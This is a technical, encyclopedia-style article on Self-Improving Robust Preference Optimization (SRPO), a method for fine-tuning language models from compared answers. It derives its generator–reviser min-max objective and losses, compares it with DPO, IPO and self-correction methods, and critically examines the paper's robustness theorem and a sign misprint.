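# Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO)

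## Background: learning from compared answers, and two problems SRPO addresses

Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. It trains one model both to answer prompts and to improve existing answers. Eugene Choi, Arash Ahmadian, Matthieu Geist, Olivier Pietquin and Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar developed it at Cohere, a company that builds language models. They introduced it in a June 2024 preprint, *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, and presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. At least four unrelated training methods share the acronym: Setwise Relative Policy Optimization (*SRPO*, 2026), Self-Reflective Policy Optimization (*SRPO*, 2026), a history-resampling method (*SRPO*, 2025) and a sample-routing method (*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation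 Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, 2026).

The second version of the paper makes a broader case for SRPO than the first. In the June 2024 abstract, Choi and colleagues named one fault in existing methods, that the best model they can reach depends on the task behind the training data, and called SRPO "completely robust" to a change of task. In the ICLR abstract, they dropped "completely" and first described another fault, that a model trained on preferences has no built-in way to correct its mistakes when it answers.

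### Preference data and the reference model

A record of preference data holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual way to collect these records. Developers fine-tune a model on good example answers, then sample two answers from it for each prompt and ask human labellers which is better. The answers come from the sampling distribution, $\mu$. People disagree, so each label is one draw from a preference probability $p(y' \succ y|x)$, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y'$ to $y$.

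A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor during training. Without one, Rafailov and colleagues warn, the model can drift to answers unlike any that people judged, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty from whatever they maximise. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and the reference model:

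$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The logarithm in this sum is the answer's log-ratio, $r(y)$. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are log 1.6 ≈ 0.47 and log 0.4 ≈ −0.92, a difference of about 1.39. The KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92), or about 0.19. The change is therefore worthwhile only if it increases human approval by at least 0.19 when $\beta = 1$, or by at least 0.019 when $\beta = 0.1$.

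### The DPO and IPO losses

The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model by trial and error to score well on it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that each answer has a score $s(x,y)$ and that preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

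$$p(y_w \succ y_l|x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If a model maximises the average score minus the KL penalty, then $s(x,y)$ equals $\beta r(y)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Preference probabilities can then be written with log-ratios in place of scores, and fitting them to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

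$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

If the data show that 80% of people prefer one of two answers, the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of $\beta$ times the log-ratio difference equals 0.8. At $\beta = 1$, that difference is 1.39, the same as for the model with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in the example above.

When the labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so no finite difference minimises it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the best model under DPO then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, however heavy the penalty. Small samples make unanimous labels likely even where people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labellers will all pick it about half the time (0.8³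 ≈ 0.51), and a dataset with one label per pair always looks unanimous. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, but then the stopping point determines how far the model moves from the reference model, which $\beta$ is meant to control.

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as the repair. IPO needs no scores and no Bradley–Terry model. It maximises the preference probability itself, averaged over the trained model's answers and over rival answers from $\mu$, minus the same KL penalty. The loss on a dataset is a squared error:

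$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\Big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right].$$

Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$. The target is $1/(2\beta)$ because the derivation counts every comparison twice, once in each order. The target is $1/\beta$ when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does, and the two squared errors combine into one with the target halfway between.

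IPO therefore pushes the log-ratio difference towards a fixed finite number and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. With two answers, a uniform reference model and unanimous labels, the preferred answer gets probability $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ at $\beta = 1$ and about 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$. With an 80% preference, a fifth of the labels favour the other answer, and the difference settles at $0.3/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.57, compared with 0.8 under DPO, so the same $\beta$ does not constrain the two methods equally.

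### An answer's score depends on its sampled rivals

The model that minimises the IPO loss, given unlimited data, has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot|x)}\big[p(y \succ y'|x)\big]\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponent is the average preference for $y$ over answers drawn from $\mu$. IPO thus scores an answer by how it fares against whatever the data collectors happened to sample.

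With only two possible answers, the sampling distribution $\mu$ doesn't affect the result, because the log-ratio difference is $(p - \tfrac12)/\beta$ for any $\mu$ that gives both some probability. With three answers, it can matter. Suppose people comparing three summaries of the same text prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. A is preferred to both of the others. But if the three appear equally often in the data, A's average preference is 0.57 and B's is 0.62 (a comparison of an answer with itself counts as 0.5). With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO makes B about 1.6 times as likely as A, because B's large margin over C raises its average. Now suppose people's preferences stay the same but a better model writes the data, so that C makes up only a tenth of the answers and A and B share the rest equally. The averages become 0.555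 for A and 0.50 for B, and IPO makes A about 1.7 times as likely as B.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, show that such reversals are a general feature of IPO. No fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will rank an answer first whenever it beats every other answer head to head. They also prove that, for any number of answers above two, there are consistent preferences under which the choice of $\mu$ can move the best answer to any rank except last.

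The same paper shows that IPO puts the answers in the right order for every $\mu$ if preferences grow stronger along the ranking, meaning that people prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C. Preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model have this property, but those among the three summaries do not. Even when the property holds, the sampling distribution affects how far apart the probabilities are. Chen and colleagues also prove that when one answer beats all the others, some $\mu$ puts it on top, typically one that favours answers people like. Collecting better data is therefore an alternative to a new training method, although it requires some prior knowledge of the preferences that the data are meant to reveal.

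Choi and colleagues make this criticism of both IPO and DPO, though in theory it doesn't apply to DPO where the Bradley–Terry model holds. In practice, they worry that a model will face tasks where good answers look very different from those in $\mu$. An average over comparisons with answers from $\mu$ is then a poor guide to what people would want.

### No learned way to correct an answer

The other problem is that DPO and IPO don't teach a model to correct the mistakes it makes after training. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An early mistake stays in the text and can lead to more, which researchers call exposure bias. The DPO and IPO losses contain only probabilities of the form $\pi(y|x)$, where the model produces an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A user can still ask the trained model to revise its answer,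 but the preference training gave it no practice in reading an answer and improving it.

Prompting alone is the easiest remedy. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), the model is shown its own answer and asked to improve it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Accuracy fell from 52.8% on the first attempt to 51.8% on the second. With a plain instruction to fix any error, it fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, mostly because the model replaced right answers with wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues attribute Self-Refine's originally reported gains to weak prompts for the first answer, which left easy room for improvement.

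In supervised training on corrections, developers collect triples of a prompt, a flawed answer and a corrected answer, and train the model to produce the corrected answer from the other two. Choi and colleagues object that such triples are expensive to collect and that standard datasets do not contain them. More seriously, they argue, the model may learn to predict the corrected answer from the prompt alone, in which case it would not learn to revise.

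Experiments by Kumar and colleagues support the general worry, though they saw a different kind of failure. They paired wrong answers with right ones from the same model and fine-tuned on the pairs. On MATH, the second attempt beat the first by only 1.8 percentage points. When they added pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes, the model learned to leave its answer alone. Both attempts scored 55.0%, and no problem changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They also found that training made the model better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones, because its mistakes no longer matched those in the training set.

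Kumar and colleagues then turned to reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own current answers. The simple version also failed, because a model can score as well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and leaving it unchanged as by correcting itself, and training drifted toward leaving the answer unchanged. Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), adds two safeguards. An initial stage rewards only the second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the base model would write. The main stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the improvement between them. On MATH, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a version built on Gemini 1.0 Pro rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

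SCoRe appeared three months after the first SRPO preprint, and the revised SRPO paper responds to it. Choi and colleagues argue that because SCoRe maximises the reward of the final answer, the model can ignore its first answer and simply solve the problem again. The bonus does not fully resolve this problem. The first answer's reward is already fixed when the model writes its second, so the bonus only subtracts a constant, and the best second answer is still whatever the checker accepts. The results suggest that the trained model makes some use of its first answer. On MATH, it turned 5.8% of problems from wrong to right and only 1.4% from right to wrong, and a model that started afresh would probably spoil more than that. But this evidence is inconclusive, because easy problems tend to come out right both times anyway. SCoRe is also hard to use on preference data because it needs a checker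 during training, such as a known solution or a set of software tests, and a summary or a piece of advice has none.

Later work has found other uses for trained reflection. Self-Reflective Policy Optimization, published in August 2026, trains a model on the answers it gives after reflecting on its work. It reached 73.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, 3.3 points more than training on the outputs of a larger teacher model and 5.3 points more than GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. This is evidence that a model's own reflections can be good training material. However, the score measures only final accuracy, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers the model went on to repair.

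Choi and colleagues use preference data that developers already have to teach models the missing skill of revision. Each preference pair contains a worse and a better answer to the same prompt, which is most of what a model needs to practise revising, and no new labels are required. In SRPO, the model learns to revise a given answer into one that people would prefer. A min-max objective combines this with a second aim, which is to produce first answers that leave as little as possible to improve.

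## The min-max objective and the loss used in training

In SRPO, the model acts as the generator, $\pi$, when it answers a prompt $x$ directly, and as the reviser, $\pi_\dagger$, when it reads the prompt and an answer $y$ and writes a new answer $y'$. Choi and colleagues define the objective for each prompt as

$$J^*(x)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi_\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}_{\substack{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)\\ y'\sim\pi_\dagger(\cdot|y,x)}}\Big[p(y'\succ y|x)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}}\,|\,y,x)+\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}\,|\,x)\Big].$$

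The first term is the chance that a person prefers the revision to the original answer. The reviser maximises it and the generator minimises it. The second term penalises the reviser for moving away from the revisions that the reference model would write, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y,x)$. This penalty has a minus sign because the reviser is maximising, while the generator's penalty has a plus sign because the generator is minimising. Both penalties have the same weight $\beta$.

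The reviser can always repeat the answer it receives, which counts as a 50% preference. If we ignore the penalties, the generator can therefore do no better than hold the reviser to 50%, and it can do that only if some answer is at least as good as every alternative. No such answer exists among A, B and C if two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever of the three the generator writes, the reviser can reply with another that wins two thirds of the time.

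### Two related games

The earlier *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) also sets two players against each other. Its goal is a model whose answers people prefer, on average, to those of any competing model. Azar and Geist worked on both this paper and SRPO. In the Nash method, the opponent doesn't see the answer it has to beat, so in the A–B–C cycle, a generator that picks each answer a third of the time limits the opponent to a 50% win rate.

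This difference also decides how hard the game is to solve. The best reply of an opponent that cannot see $y$ is

$$\pi'(y'|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[p(y'\succ y|x)\big]\Big),$$

which contains an average over everything the generator might write. Each change to the generator changes the best reply, so Munos and colleagues approach the solution in many small steps. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, samples new answers as the model changes and compares them with a learned preference model. They prove that its distance from the solution shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps when the answers fit in a table. SRPO's reviser sees $y$, and its best reply to $y$ is the same however often the generator writes it. Choi and colleagues can therefore solve for the reviser first, on paper, and then for the generator.

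*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) studies the same game as SRPO, but with a separate penalty weight for each player. It does not cite SRPO. It solves the game online. The model writes an answer and a revision, a preference model compares the two, and the reviser learns faster than the generator. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the revision beat the first answer in 60.5% of comparisons.

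### Solving for the reviser and the generator

Fix one answer $y$. The reviser has to maximise an expected score, $p(y'\succ y|x)$, minus a KL penalty. This is the same problem that underlies DPO, with a preference probability in place of the score, and its solution has the same form:

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y'|y,x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y,x)\,\exp\big(p(y'\succ y|x)/\beta\big)}{Z(y,x)},\qquad Z(y,x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y,x)\,\exp\big(p(y'\succ y|x)/\beta\big).$$

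Taking logarithms gives the reviser's log-ratio, $r_\dagger(y'|y)=p(y'\succ y|x)/\beta-\log Z(y,x)$. The preference probability minus $\beta$ times this log-ratio equals $\beta\log Z(y,x)$ for every $y'$, so this is the value of the reviser's objective at $y$ after the penalty is subtracted. The value is close to the preference probability of the best available revision when $\beta$ is very small, and close to the average preference probability over the reference model's revisions when $\beta$ is very large.

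The generator then minimises the expected gain plus its own penalty:

$$\min_\pi\;\beta\sum_y\pi(y|x)\left[\log Z(y,x)+\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z(y,x)}.$$

A large $Z$ means that good revisions are easy to find, so the generator favours answers that are hard to improve. The corresponding proof by Pásztor and colleagues has the same formula for the reviser but a different generator, because it leaves the reviser's penalty out of the generator's problem.

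The three summaries from the background section (A preferred to B and to C 60% of the time, B to C 95% of the time) show the effect. With uniform reference models and $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 86 for A, 184 for B and 4,637 for C. The generator writes A with probability 0.67, B with 0.31 and C with 0.01. B's large margin over C doesn't help it here, because the generator favors summaries that are hard to improve by revision, and revising B to A improves it.

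Setting $y'=y$ in the solution for the reviser's log-ratio gives $r_\dagger(y|y)=1/(2\beta)-\log Z(y,x)$, while the solution for the generator's log-ratio is $r(y)=-\log Z(y,x)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The two log-ratios therefore differ only by a constant for a given prompt, so training raises the generator's probability of an answer together with the reviser's probability of returning that answer unchanged.

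### Removing Z, and a misprint

$Z$ is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. As in DPO, subtraction removes it. Write $c(x)$ for the constant in the generator's log-ratio, so that $\log Z(y,x)=c(x)-r(y)$. Put this into the reviser's log-ratio, once for revising $y$ into $y'$ and once for the reverse:

$$\frac{p(y'\succ y|x)}{\beta}=r_\dagger(y'|y)-r(y)+c(x),\qquad \frac{p(y\succ y'|x)}{\beta}=r_\dagger(y|y')-r(y')+c(x).$$

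The two preference probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the second equation from the first therefore leaves $(2p(y'\succ y|x)-1)/\beta$ on the left, and rearranging gives

$$p(y'\succ y|x)=\frac12+\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[r_\dagger(y'|y)-r_\dagger(y|y')+r(y')-r(y)\Big].$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side is a log-ratio that a training program can compute. Unlike the corresponding equation in DPO, this one holds for any preference probabilities, including those where the preferences form a cycle.

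Equations 4 and 14 of the ICLR paper mistakenly have $r(y)-r(y')$ where the result above has $r(y')-r(y)$. The arXiv version of April 2025 has the same error. The two lines just before Equation 14 are correct, and subtracting them gives the signs shown here. Equation 14 of the June 2024 preprint by Choi and colleagues is also correct, as is Equation 16, the sample loss, in every version. If someone trained on Equation 4 as printed, then with the reviser at its optimum, the generator's optimal policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,Z(y,x)$, which favours the answers that are easiest to improve.

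### The two sample losses

To train on this result, Choi and colleagues penalise the squared difference between its two sides. A preference dataset contains labels instead of probabilities, but the average label is the probability, so swapping one for the other doesn't move the minimum of a squared error. Both orders of a labelled pair give the same error, and up to a constant factor the joint loss for the two roles (Equation 16) is

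$$\hat L(\pi,\pi_\dagger)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(\beta\big[r_\dagger(y_w|y_l)-r_\dagger(y_l|y_w)+r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big]-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

A second loss trains the reviser alone. It comes from comparing a revision with a plain repetition of $y$. Both have the same $Z(y,x)$, so subtracting their log-ratios gives $r_\dagger(y'|y)-r_\dagger(y|y)=(p(y'\succ y|x)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. With labels in place of probabilities, this becomes Equation 15:

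$$\hat L_\dagger(\pi_\dagger)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\big[r_\dagger(y_w|y_l)-r_\dagger(y_l|y_l)\big]\Big)^2+\Big(\tfrac12-\beta\big[r_\dagger(y_w|y_w)-r_\dagger(y_l|y_w)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

Dividing either square by $\beta^2$ gives the IPO loss, except that the prompt contains an answer as well as $x$. Each labelled pair therefore supplies two IPO examples. If the prompt contains the rejected answer, the model learns to replace it with the preferred one, and if it contains the preferred answer, the model learns to keep it rather than switch to the rejected one.

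The full loss is a weighted sum, $\hat L_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat L+\alpha\hat L_\dagger$. One section of the ICLR paper swaps the weights, but its sample loss and experiments use the weights above. The training loss also drops constants that appear in the paper's theorem, which multiplies the joint loss by four and the reviser-only loss by two, so $\alpha=0.5$ in a training program corresponds to $\alpha=1/3$ in the theorem.

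### One network and two prompts

Choi and colleagues use a single network as both generator and reviser, and the prompt determines its role. Separate networks would double the memory needed for training. In their experiments on summarising Reddit posts, the generator's prompt contains the post and a request for a precise and concise summary. The reviser's prompt includes the same request and adds a field called "EXAMPLE SUMMARY", which holds the answer to be revised. It contains no instruction to improve that answer, so the model has to learn to do so from training. Pásztor and colleagues, by contrast, tell their model to "Improve the previous answer!"

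Training starts from a copy of the reference model. One step takes a batch of preference records and does the following for each:

1. Build three prompts: $x$ alone, $x$ with the rejected answer, and $x$ with the preferred answer.
2. Compute the log-probability of both answers after each prompt, which makes six numbers, and subtract the reference model's values to get six log-ratios.
3. Put the log-ratios into $\hat L_\alpha$, average over the batch, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss.

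DPO and IPO need only the two log-ratios for $x$ alone. SRPO therefore processes about three times as many answers per record, on longer prompts. But it generates no text during training and needs neither a reward model nor a preference model.

At the first step all six log-ratios are zero, so the joint loss is 1 and the reviser-only loss is 0.5. The two losses then push on the six probabilities as follows:

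| Probability | Joint loss | Reviser-only loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, given $x$ | up | no effect |
| Rejected answer, given $x$ | down | no effect |
| Preferred answer, given $x$ and the rejected one | up | up |
| Rejected answer, given $x$ and itself | no effect | down |
| Preferred answer, given $x$ and itself | no effect | up |
| Rejected answer, given $x$ and the preferred one | down | down |

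After training, the model writes a first answer from the generator's prompt. A program copies that answer into the reviser's prompt, and the model writes a revision. For each further round, the program replaces the answer in the reviser's prompt with the latest revision. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of the same name, describes the same loop. The method has no stopping rule, so the user must choose the number of revisions.

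Even a perfectly trained reviser can make answers worse if $\beta$ is too large. In the three-summary example, with $\beta=0.1$, the reviser keeps the best summary, A, only 58% of the time. One round of revision lowers the share of A from 67% to 62% and raises that of C, the worst, from 1% to 14%. At $\beta=0.01$, the value Choi and colleagues used for summarisation, the reviser would keep A more than 99.9% of the time. These figures assume a reference model that picks each revision with equal probability. A reference model that tended to repeat the answer in its prompt would do less harm.

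### Which values of α recover the solution

Theorem 1 of the ICLR paper states that minimising the loss solves the min-max problem for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The equations support this only when $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

At $\alpha=1$, only the reviser loss remains. It determines the reviser completely, but it contains no $\pi(y|x)$, so its value is the same for every generator. In principle, one could compute the right generator from the reviser, since their log-ratios are linked, but the loss does not train the network to follow that link. When both roles share the weights of a single network, training the reviser also changes the first answers. That may be why Choi and colleagues measured good results at $\alpha=1$, but the theorem does not predict those results.

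At $\alpha=0$, only the joint loss remains, and it gives one equation for each pair of answers. With $n$ possible answers, there are $n(n-1)/2$ equations for the $n^2-1$ free probabilities of the generator and reviser combined. For two answers, that is one equation for three unknowns.

Suppose there are two possible answers, $y_w$ and $y_l$, and 80% of people prefer $y_w$. Let $\beta=1$ and let the reference models be uniform. In the true solution, the generator writes $y_w$ with probability 0.57, and the reviser changes $y_l$ to $y_w$ with probability 0.57 and $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability 0.43. But the joint loss only requires that $r_\dagger(y_w|y_l)-r_\dagger(y_l|y_w)+r(y_w)-r(y_l)$ equal 0.6. An untrained generator, which writes each answer half the time, meets this condition if the reviser's two probabilities are 0.67 and 0.37. A generator that writes $y_w$ only 20% of the time also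 meets it if the reviser's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.12.

The same is true for any finite number of answers. Take any generator that gives each answer some probability, and for $y'\neq y$ choose a reviser with

$$r_\dagger(y'|y)=\frac{p(y'\succ y|x)-\tfrac12}{\beta}+\frac{r(y)-r(y')}{2}-k.$$

The constant $k$ cancels in the joint loss, and the other terms satisfy every equation exactly. A large enough $k$ keeps the total probability of changing $y$ below one. The remaining probability is assigned to repeating $y$, which does not enter the joint loss. Every such generator, including the reference model, can therefore reach the minimum at $\alpha=0$. The generator that training finds depends on the starting point and the optimiser. Choi and colleagues used $\alpha=0$ in their synthetic test of robustness, so the theorem cannot explain the outcome of that test.

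The theorem holds for any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, as long as the data cover every answer. The true solution brings both expected losses to zero, so any other minimiser must too. A reviser-only loss of zero determines the reviser, and a joint loss of zero then determines the generator. The value of $\alpha$ makes no difference with unlimited data and a network that can represent the solution, but in real training it affects how much of the network's capacity goes to each loss.

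A later method, *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), trains the generator separately. It keeps SRPO's reviser-only loss but replaces the joint loss with DPO's, again weighted by $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Any $\alpha$ below 1 then trains the generator directly, but this gives up the min-max objective, so the generator no longer learns to write answers that are hard to improve. Zeng and colleagues also had the model revise its own answers to make new training data. After two rounds of this, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached win rates, corrected for answer length, of 45.0% with first answers and 62.3% with revisions on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. A model can thus learn to revise well without the joint loss, although these results don't show whether the joint loss would have produced better first answers.

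## What the robustness claim proves and where it stops

The abstract of the ICLR paper no longer calls SRPO "completely robust", but in the discussion section Choi and colleagues still conclude that it is "completely robust to changes in μ". They argue that $\mu$ appears in IPO's optimum but not in the formula for SRPO's best reviser or best generator. The result holds for one prompt at a time, when the data are unlimited, every possible answer has some probability under $\mu$, and the model can represent the solution. If these conditions hold and $\alpha$ is strictly between 0 and 1, changing $\mu$ changes neither the generator nor the reviser that training finds.

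### Why the sampling distribution drops out

In all three methods, $\mu$ determines how often each pair of answers appears in the data, and so how much an error on that pair adds to the loss. These weights matter only if some error has to remain. IPO has one log-ratio per answer and is trained to make the difference $r(y)-r(y')$ equal $(p(y\succ y'|x)-\tfrac12)/\beta$ for every pair. With three or more answers there are more pairs than free log-ratios, so IPO usually can't fit every pair exactly, and the pairs that $\mu$ produces most often have the most influence on the fit. SRPO's reviser has a separate distribution for each answer it might receive, which gives it enough free values to fit every preference exactly, so its total error can be zero under any weights.

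The robustness argument requires a network large enough to fit every preference. A smaller network has to trade accuracy on some preferences for accuracy on others, so the result depends on $\mu$ again. In their summarisation experiments, Choi and colleagues trained only small matrices added to a 7-billion-parameter model and kept its original weights fixed, so an exact fit was unlikely.

Missing answers are a more serious problem. Azar and colleagues show that if $\mu$ never produces one of three answers, infinitely many models minimise the IPO loss. IPO still fixes the odds between the two answers that do appear, but SRPO doesn't. Its loss determines how the reviser divides probability between those two answers, not how much the reviser gives the third. The generator's odds depend on that amount, so any generator that gives each answer some probability can reach zero loss, whatever the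 value of $\alpha$.

A language model gives almost any text a nonzero probability, however tiny, so the coverage condition usually holds in theory. But a preference dataset typically has only a few answers per prompt, often two. What SRPO learns about other answers depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't address.

### The three-answer example

Choi and colleagues illustrate the claim with three answers and no prompt. People prefer $y_2$ to $y_0$ 70% of the time, $y_2$ to $y_1$ 75% of the time, and $y_0$ to $y_1$ 99% of the time. One dataset samples the answers uniformly. The other draws $y_1$, the worst answer, 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. With $\beta=1$ and uniform reference models, the exact optima for $(y_0,y_1,y_2)$ are:

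| Method | Uniform μ | μ = (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| SRPO | (0.36, 0.26, 0.39) | (0.36, 0.26, 0.39) |
| IPO | (0.36, 0.26, 0.38) | (0.39, 0.26, 0.35) |
| DPO | (0.40, 0.07, 0.53) | (0.63, 0.06, 0.31) |

The generator's probabilities in the SRPO row are proportional to $1/Z$, where $Z$ is 1.56 for $y_0$, 2.15 for $y_1$ and 1.43 for $y_2$. In the IPO row, skewing the data raises the average preference for $y_0$ from 0.60 to 0.81, because most of the answers it is compared with are now $y_1$. The average for $y_2$ rises only from 0.65 to 0.71. IPO ranks $y_0$ first whenever $y_1$ makes up more than about 45% of the sampled answers, however the rest is divided.

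Choi and colleagues also trained all three methods on 10,000 sampled pairs from each distribution. With uniform data, every method ranked $y_2$ first. With skewed data, IPO and DPO ranked $y_0$ first, while SRPO still ranked $y_2$ first. SRPO's probabilities differed slightly between the two runs, which they attribute to the finite data. The sample sizes support this explanation, since only about 450 of the skewed pairs compare $y_0$ with $y_2$, versus about 2,200 of the uniform pairs. More than half of the skewed pairs compare an answer with itself.

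The SRPO run used $\alpha=0$, where the loss alone does not determine the generator. The starting point probably helped. To a first approximation, plain gradient descent from uniform probabilities ends near (0.37, 0.22, 0.40) for either $\mu$, which is close to the true optimum and has the probabilities in the same order. Choi and colleagues used the Adam optimiser instead, so this is only a rough guide to their run. A value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 would have tested the theorem more directly.

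### When DPO depends on the sampling distribution

The paper is right that DPO changes with $\mu$ in this example, but the formula it gives for DPO is wrong here. Equation 18 of the ICLR paper gives DPO's optimum as

$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu(\cdot|x)}\Big[\log\frac{p(y\succ y'|x)}{1-p(y\succ y'|x)}\Big]\Big)$$

and concludes that DPO depends strongly on $\mu$. Choi and colleagues take the formula from Azar and colleagues, who prove it only for preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model. In that case the logarithm is a difference of scores, $s(x,y)-s(x,y')$. Averaging over $\mu$ leaves $s(x,y)$ minus a constant that is the same for every answer, and the constant disappears when the probabilities are normalised. The formula is therefore valid exactly where $\mu$ has no effect.

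For other preferences, Chen and colleagues give the condition that DPO's optimum satisfies. With $s_i=\beta r(y_i)$, and $P_{ij}$ for the probability that people prefer $y_i$ to $y_j$, it is

$$\sum_j\mu_j\,P_{ij}=\sum_j\mu_j\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)\quad\text{for every answer } i.$$

DPO thus matches each answer's average win rate under $\mu$, but can get individual pairs wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that the solution is the same for every $\mu$ if and only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. DPO and IPO switch to $y_0$ together because both rank answers by average preference (leaving aside any differences in the reference model). DPO does so because the right-hand side of its matching condition increases with $s_i$.

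The example is far from a Bradley–Terry model. Such a model, fit to people's preferences for $y_0$ over $y_1$ and for $y_2$ over $y_1$, would predict that about 97% of people prefer $y_0$ to $y_2$, but only 30% do. For uniform $\mu$, Equation 18 predicts (0.63, 0.03, 0.34), ranking $y_0$ first. But the paper's DPO run ranked $y_2$ first, as the correct condition predicts.

How much this matters in practice depends on how badly the Bradley–Terry model fits real preferences. The model cannot represent cycles, and *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that a population's averaged preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, their averaged preferences form the two-thirds cycle from the previous section. Where people broadly agree on what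 makes an answer good, the Bradley–Terry model may fit well, and DPO's dependence on $\mu$ then does little harm.

### The reference reviser takes over the role of μ

SRPO's optimum still depends on a distribution of comparison answers, namely the revisions that the reference model would write, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y,x)$. An answer's score depends on $Z(y,x)$, the average of $\exp(p(y'\succ y|x)/\beta)$ over those revisions. When $\beta$ is large, the generator's formula approaches IPO's, with the reference reviser in place of $\mu$. The approximation is already good at $\beta=1$, which is why the SRPO and IPO rows of the table nearly agree for uniform $\mu$.

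If the reference reviser has the skewed distribution (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), whatever answer it receives, and everything else is uniform, SRPO's optimum becomes about (0.38, 0.26, 0.36). The answer $y_0$ has the highest probability, as it did under IPO when $\mu$ was skewed. In this setting SRPO is sensitive to the same distortion, which now comes from the reference model.

This would matter less if the reference model were unrelated to the preference data, but the model that writes the sampled answers usually also serves as the reference, so $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ are the same. If that model also ignored the answer it was asked to revise, its revisions would follow $\mu$ too. When the sampled answers, the reference and the revisions all follow the skewed distribution and $\beta=1$, SRPO and IPO both give about (0.20, 0.62, 0.18). Both give the worst answer the highest probability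 because they stay close to a reference model that favours it.

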